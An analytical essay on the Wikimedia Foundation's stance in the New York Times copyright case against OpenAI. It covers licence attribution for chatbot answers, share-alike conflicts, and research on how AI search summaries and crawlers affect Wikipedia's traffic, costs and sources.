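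Suppose an answer makes eight correct points using two newspaper articles. It would make six with only the first article, five with only the second, and none without either. The first article adds six points if it is added before the second and three if it is added after, so its value is the average, (6 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.5. The second adds five or two, for a value of 3.5. If the operator paid eight cents for the answer, the first publisher would get 4.5 cents and the second 3.5.

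This works well for publishers that have signed up, but it does not help with the millions of small sites that have no contract with any AI company and publish no licence. The operator could link to those pages without copying them into the prompt, or leave them out. Either way, the chatbot's answers would sometimes be worse.

### Many sources and conflicting licences

Crediting every source behind an answer, even fifty of them, would be easy but not very useful to the reader. Working out which of them shaped the answer is much harder. An operator could remove one source at a time and see whether the answer changes, but Hardinges and Bejan write that doing this passage by passage could take hundreds of reruns per answer. Researchers have developed approximations that take less computation. One, ContextCite, tries random subsets of the sources and estimates each source's effect from the results.

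The licence does not require anyone to solve that problem. Its conditions depend on whether the answer contains a source's protected expression, and a source can heavily influence an answer while supplying only facts. The operator has both the answer and the excerpts that went into the prompt, so it can compare their wording. Software can find copied phrases easily. Close paraphrases are harder to detect, but an operator that is unsure can give credit anyway.

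Share-alike licences cause a harder problem when a model blends its sources. Suppose one paragraph closely paraphrases both the Wikipedia article and a birdwatching guide under CC BY-NC-SA. No single licence can cover the new paragraph, because Wikipedia's licence requires it to permit commercial use and the guide's licence requires it to forbid commercial use. A commercial chatbot might not be able to use the guide's wording at all. As with share-alike generally, the operator can avoid the conflict by separating the passages or using only the facts.

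Developers who publish models trained on openly licensed text have the same difficulty and are less able to avoid it. The Common Pile, a dataset of public domain and openly licensed text, includes Wikipedia. Its creators trained two models on it and released them under the Apache licence, which has no share-alike condition. A user asked whether the models should be under CC BY-SA instead, or whether they combined several incompatible licences. According to Clayoquot and Bayer, nobody had replied almost two weeks later.

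SILO avoids this by keeping Wikipedia out of the training data and putting it in a separate store, which the model searches when it answers. Its developers can change the store at any time, for example to remove a work whose owner objects. The design supports part of the Foundation's case, since it shows that a developer can track retrieved text far more easily than text that has gone into a model's weights.

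An operator also has to know what licence a page is under, but software that keeps only the main text may have dropped the notice. Other sites republish Wikipedia, sometimes with the wrong licence or none. The Common Pile paper warns of "license laundering", in which someone who does not own a work redistributes it under a false licence. An operator can reduce these errors by fetching Wikipedia's text from Wikipedia, but for much of the web it would have to rely on the licence each site states.

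### How far current chatbots comply

Retrieval has made it much easier to give credit. Hardinges and Bejan explain that Anthropic's Claude splits the pages it retrieves into numbered chunks, cites by number the chunks that support its claims, and turns the numbers into links. These citations show that a page supports a statement, though the model may have learned the statement elsewhere. That matters little for the licence if the link leads to the article whose wording the answer repeats.

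A study led by the AI Disclosures Project found that leading chatbots with web search gave no attribution in more than 30 per cent of their responses. The researchers blamed design choices more than technical limits, since the best systems already gave thorough citations. The figure doesn't measure licence violations, because an uncited answer may have used only facts or public domain text.

If ChatGPT quotes a paragraph from Wikipedia and links to the article, it has probably met most of the credit condition. But the user does not learn from a bare link that the text is free to reuse, or that a paraphrase is under the same licence, so the Foundation's complaint about ChatGPT has some basis. Hardinges and Bejan likewise say that chatbots' citations often lack some of the four items Creative Commons recommends: title, author, source and licence.

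The Foundation has published an attribution framework that has a section for AI assistants and treats the source, title and link as essential. It also recommends signs of reliability, such as the number of references and the date of the last update, and invitations to edit or donate. The Foundation's engineers planned a service that would supply these details in one place. According to Wikimedia's *[Hypothesis] 5.3.3*, the planning page for that project, counting the contributors to a busy article such as the one on Donald Trump could otherwise take more than 100 requests to Wikipedia's servers.

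Much of this guidance goes beyond the licence. Section 3 does not require a chatbot to show how many references an article has or to invite its users to become editors. The engineers say on the same page that they are asking developers to adopt the standards "out of a sense of goodwill", and they worry that companies will adopt only the items that are easiest to add or that the licence requires.

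## Would an extreme ruling either way threaten the open web?

The open web consists of pages that anyone can read and link to without payment or login. The Wikimedia Foundation believes an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten it, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026). In its announcement, which The A.V. Club quotes, the Foundation predicts that if Judge Stein restricts fair use too much, technology may suffer and projects like Wikipedia may have fewer useful tools. It also predicts that the web may become more closed if he treats everything as fair use, and that Wikipedia's volunteers may then have fewer sources to draw on.

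Good evidence supports one step in the second prediction, that AI answers take some readers away from Wikipedia. There is much weaker evidence that publishers will respond with paywalls, or that costlier training would deprive volunteers of tools they need.

### How a narrow ruling could affect Wikipedia's tools

The first prediction assumes that developers would need permission to train on protected works, that many could not afford it, and that volunteers would then lose software that helps them catch vandalism and copied text.

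Wikipedia depends on automation. Approved bots made nearly 40 per cent of its edits in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. But many of these bots do routine jobs, such as updating statistics and fixing links, that don't require a language model. A program that detects vandalism can learn from Wikipedia's own edit history, which the site's licence already allows it to copy. The volunteers' tool for finding copied text has to fetch web pages, so the law on scraping affects it more than the law on AI training does.

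A narrow ruling would mainly threaten tools built on general language models, such as a program that reads an article and flags sentences its footnotes do not support. Developers train these models on far more text than Wikipedia contains. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* argues that smaller companies could not get permission for that much text. Sag accepts that collective licensing can handle millions of rights, as the music organisation ASCAP does for songs, but does not think it can handle billions.

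If the necessary licences cost $50 million a year, a company that spends $5 billion on its models would pay 1 per cent more, while a university group that spends $500,000 and gives its model away would owe a hundred times its budget. Fees based on revenue would be lower for the university group, but it would still have to find the copyright owners and negotiate with them.

Even so, volunteers could keep using any model they had already downloaded, and developers could still train new ones on openly licensed text, as the Common Pile team did. The Department of Justice warned Stein that a narrow ruling would weaken American AI companies against foreign competitors. If the department is right, those competitors would keep training models, and volunteers could use the ones they release. A narrow ruling would therefore probably leave Wikipedia with fewer and weaker tools, and make it more dependent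 on the large companies that could afford licences.

### The ruling on book summaries

A narrow reading of fair use could also endanger some Wikipedia articles. When Stein let the authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs proceed in October 2025, he wrote that an observer could easily find its summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel because it repeated the plot, characters and themes. Sag argued in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)* that this reasoning puts thousands of Wikipedia entries at risk.

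Sag compared ChatGPT's summary of a 694-page book with Wikipedia's. ChatGPT's has about 580 words and Wikipedia's about 800, and both cover the book's main conflicts. Stein had likened ChatGPT's summary to works that other courts found too similar to their sources, including a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* notes that the guide was 128 pages long.

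Techdirt's headline overstates the ruling, which left fair use undecided. Wikipedia would have a better fair use defence than OpenAI, because a nonprofit publishes its summaries for free, usually with information about how the author wrote the book and what critics thought of it. But Wikipedia's licence lets other people sell its text, and a company that printed the plot summaries in a paid guide would have to defend itself. Techdirt says getting a fair use ruling costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which hardly any volunteer could pay.

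Sag's warning is a good reason to keep fair use broad enough to protect summaries. The authors' current motion does not ask for judgment on outputs, so Stein probably won't say more about novels in this round.

Stein's ruling on Browse could matter more. A volunteer who writes about an earthquake from ten newspaper reports gives readers a reason to skip all ten. If Stein ruled against retrieval simply because it replaces visits to the source, a publisher could try the same argument against Wikipedia. Wikipedia would have a good answer, because the volunteer took only facts and did not copy the reports into a prompt. It would be safer still if Stein based his ruling on how closely an answer follows its source's wording and structure.

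### Do AI answers reduce visits to Wikipedia?

In October 2025, the Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent from the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and search summaries. According to Copyhype's copyright blog post *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), the New York Times gave the same percentage in July 2026 for the English edition's decline in late 2025.

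A year-on-year fall alone doesn't show what caused it. People may have turned to video, or there may have been less news to look up. Better detection of crawlers could also explain some of the fall. Many crawlers pose as human readers, and if the Foundation caught more of them in 2025 than in 2024, its count of human traffic would drop even if actual human traffic stayed the same.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best causal evidence. Google made AI-written summaries a standard part of its search results in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition are in Germany. For almost 500,000 articles that exist in both languages, the study compared monthly visits from search engines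 before and after the American launch.

Monthly search visits to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 84.3 per cent of the earlier figure, while visits to the average German article fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2 per cent. English traffic was therefore about 5.5 per cent lower than if it had followed the German trend (84.3 / 89.2 ≈ 0.945). The researchers' own model gives 5.45 per cent, and a similar comparison with French gives 4.82 per cent. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

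Without the German comparison, Google might have seemed responsible for the whole 15.7 per cent fall in English traffic, which would have overstated its effect almost threefold.

The method assumes that the two editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers tested how far their German result depends on this assumption and found that it holds if the editions drifted apart after the launch by up to 40 per cent of the largest change seen before it. A bigger drift could leave the result in doubt. The estimate is also an average that includes many readers who never saw a summary, so the effect on searches that produced one is probably larger.

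These findings suggest that the Foundation's proposed remedy, a rule that makes chatbots credit and link to Wikipedia, might not bring many readers back, though it would give volunteers recognition. Google's summaries link to some of their sources, and Wikipedia is among the sites they cite most often, yet it still lost visits.

The evidence on ChatGPT is more mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared activity before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found no significant change in the number of editors for most languages. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues suspected that such totals hide differences between articles. They had GPT-3.5 write versions of popular, recently created Wikipedia articles, measured how similar each was to the original, and compared the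 more similar half with the rest before and after the release.

Among articles up to six months old, those that GPT-3.5 could imitate well did worse than the others by about 29,000 views and seven edits a month, though the result for edits is statistically weak. Views of the articles it could imitate well barely changed, while views of the others rose. The study therefore suggests that ChatGPT held back growth, but it doesn't show that readers left. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it imitated less well may more often have covered recent events, which could have drawn readers regardless of ChatGPT.

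### Crawlers and server costs

Wikipedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to its readers. Crawlers also request pages that few people read, which the Foundation's main data centres have to supply at greater cost. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, April 2025) reported that bots produced about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. The bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024.

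The extra load leaves less room for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and a few of the Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour.

A more recent figure covers only bots associated with AI training, which make up nearly a third of the most bandwidth-intensive traffic, according to Foundation figures that Copyhype cites from the Times. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation has started to slow down some scrapers.

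A copyright ruling would do little about these costs. Wikipedia's licence already lets developers copy its text for training, so they could keep crawling even if Stein ruled against OpenAI. Such a ruling might attract more crawlers, since developers who needed permission for most other text would have more reason to collect freely licensed text.

Volunteers had been arguing about the problem long before the brief. Responding to the April 2025 post, the editor HaeB agreed that badly behaved bots were a nuisance but partly blamed the Foundation. Bulk downloads put little strain on the servers, but the Foundation had not offered a public one for the images and videos on Wikimedia Commons, its media library, for more than a decade. HaeB called its approach "all stick no carrot" and warned that limits on downloading could weaken the right to copy the whole project and continue it elsewhere, which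 protects volunteers if the Foundation ever goes wrong. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material the Foundation already supplies in other ways, so new downloads alone would not solve the problem.

HaeB's point is also relevant to the brief. The Foundation asks the court to protect open access to knowledge, and some of its volunteers will judge the Foundation by how open it keeps its own collections.

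### Are publishers closing their sites?

Many publishers already disallow AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. By May 2025, 60 per cent of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. If AI companies respect these files, their models may have easier access to misinformation than to reputable news.

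Blocking is much less common across the web as a whole. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular sites in August and September 2025. About 10.6 per cent fully blocked GPTBot, the training crawler, and 6.5 per cent blocked ChatGPT-User. The rate for GPTBot was above 14 per cent among news and politics sites. More sites refuse training than retrieval, as was also true of the largest sites in 2024. One would expect the opposite if retrieval were their main complaint. They may tolerate retrieval because it can send them some visitors.

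The growth in blocking may also be slowing. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes earlier research that found restrictions surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but rising number of sites invited AI crawlers in.

One reason for restraint may be that blocking can hurt the publisher. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75 per cent of top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. Because they did so at different times, the researchers could compare publishers that had blocked with those that had not yet. Weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks of a block. A separate panel of human users showed a similar fall, but the panel was too small to be sure of it. Some publishers later removed their blocks.

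Publishers choose when to block, and one that expects its traffic to fall may block just beforehand, so the block may not have caused the whole decline. The researchers' main analysis ends in May 2024, when chatbots sent news sites very few visitors. They think the decline more likely came from lost brand exposure when chatbots stopped mentioning the publishers than from lost chatbot referrals.

None of this directly confirms the Foundation's second prediction, because robots.txt affects only crawlers. A volunteer can still read and cite an article on a site that blocks GPTBot. Wikipedia would run short of sources only if publishers shut out human readers, most obviously with paywalls. Zhao and Berman studied crawler blocks, page design and hiring, so their results do not show whether AI has led to more paywalls. Newspapers also had paywalls long before chatbots, including the Times, which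 introduced its own in 2011.

Paywalls would not stop Wikipedia from using a source either. Its rules allow volunteers to cite articles that cost money to read, and the Foundation runs a library service that gives experienced editors free access to many of them. Paywalls would be a bigger obstacle for new editors and for readers who want to check a footnote.

The more serious risk is that publishers lose so much income that they do less reporting, which would leave less to cite even without new paywalls. Zhao and Berman found no sign of this in hiring, as the share of newspapers' job advertisements for editorial and content roles rose after ChatGPT's launch. But hiring may respond slowly, and much of the growth in AI search came later.

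A ruling that all retrieval is fair use could speed up the closing of the open web, because publishers would lose hope of legal protection and rely mainly on technical barriers. This prediction is reasonable, but nobody can measure the effect before a court issues such a ruling.

### What the Foundation itself stands to gain or lose

The Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer donors and fewer people who improve the articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. This is plausible, since most people presumably discover that they can edit or donate while reading an article. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite research suggesting that contributors have more reason to write when more people read their work. But the measured effects on editing are weaker than those on reading, and someone who visited only to look up a date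 may never have been likely to edit or donate.

AI companies also pay the Foundation through Wikimedia Enterprise. On Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, in January 2026, the Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, as *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* reports. Google had joined in 2022. Paying customers get daily copies of the data, a live feed of edits and technical support, and they can make far more requests. The prices are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Foundation's income is at stake.

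Microsoft is both a customer of the Foundation and a defendant in this case, and Perplexity's whole business is retrieval. The Foundation has asked for a rule that would restrict both companies, which makes it less likely that it wrote the brief to please its customers.

The rule would not directly raise Enterprise's income, because Enterprise sells speed and reliability and the text itself stays free, but it could help indirectly. If chatbot operators had to pay newspapers for retrieval but could quote Wikipedia in return for credit, they would have a reason to use Wikipedia more, and many would want a fast, up-to-date feed. A live feed would also make it easier to identify the article behind an answer. An operator worried about the share-alike condition might take only facts from Wikipedia, but it would still need current data.

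Wikimedia Enterprise would probably survive an extreme ruling either way. If all copying were fair use, companies would still pay for something faster than scraping. If training required permission, openly licensed text would become more valuable. The Foundation's warning therefore makes more sense as a concern about readers and sources than about Enterprise's income.

### Replies from both sides

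Supporters of broad fair use can argue that restricting retrieval would hurt the publishers it is supposed to protect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe earlier research on Google News, a service that showed headlines and links from many publishers. Visits to Spanish publishers fell when it became unavailable in Spain. A chatbot that left out newspapers to avoid paying them could also reduce their visits, particularly for small publications that few people seek out by name.

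The comparison has limits, because Google News mostly sent people to articles, whereas a chatbot may tell them enough that they don't need to visit the source. Wikipedia's experience with Google's summaries suggests the difference matters. But some sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also mention a study in which comments on Reddit increased after Google's summaries began to feature it.

Broad fair use also has benefits that traffic figures don't measure. A reader who gets a correct answer in five seconds saves time, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan stress that lost visits do not by themselves make society worse off. The U.S. government (2026) cites larger benefits, such as an OpenAI model disproving a conjecture in geometry. These examples support training more than retrieval, so the Foundation can accept them without changing its position.

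Those who want narrower fair use say the Foundation concedes too much. Copyhype argues that a court that counts the public benefits of AI must also count the costs that developers impose on the institutions they copy from, and it uses Wikipedia as its main example. It also cites a survey of 66 open-access research repositories. More than 90 per cent reported AI bots scraping their sites, and roughly two-thirds of those had suffered disruptions.

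The argument is fair about server costs, but copyright is a poor way to recover them. A bot that downloads a million public domain books strains a library's servers as much as one that downloads a million copyrighted ones. Wikipedia and many of these repositories also want people to reuse their content. They need limits on how fast crawlers work, or payment for heavy use, and the Foundation can seek both without a ruling against training.

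The argument is stronger for newspapers. Graham James, a spokesman for the Times, said that letting AI companies take content without payment would undermine the human-made work that AI needs, according to MTSU's *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. The Foundation agrees with him about retrieval, but its position on training would leave publishers unpaid when a model answers from what it has learned.

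That gap could be large. Monthly questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow fell from 200,000 in 2014 to 50,000 by late 2025, partly because many programmers turned to AI models. AI cannot explain the whole decline, since the higher figure dates from long before ChatGPT, but a model can answer many programming questions from training alone. Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that training alone can keep readers away, because they compared Wikipedia with text that GPT-3.5 wrote without searching the web. If so, the Foundation's rule on retrieval would leave part of the problem the Foundation describes unsolved.
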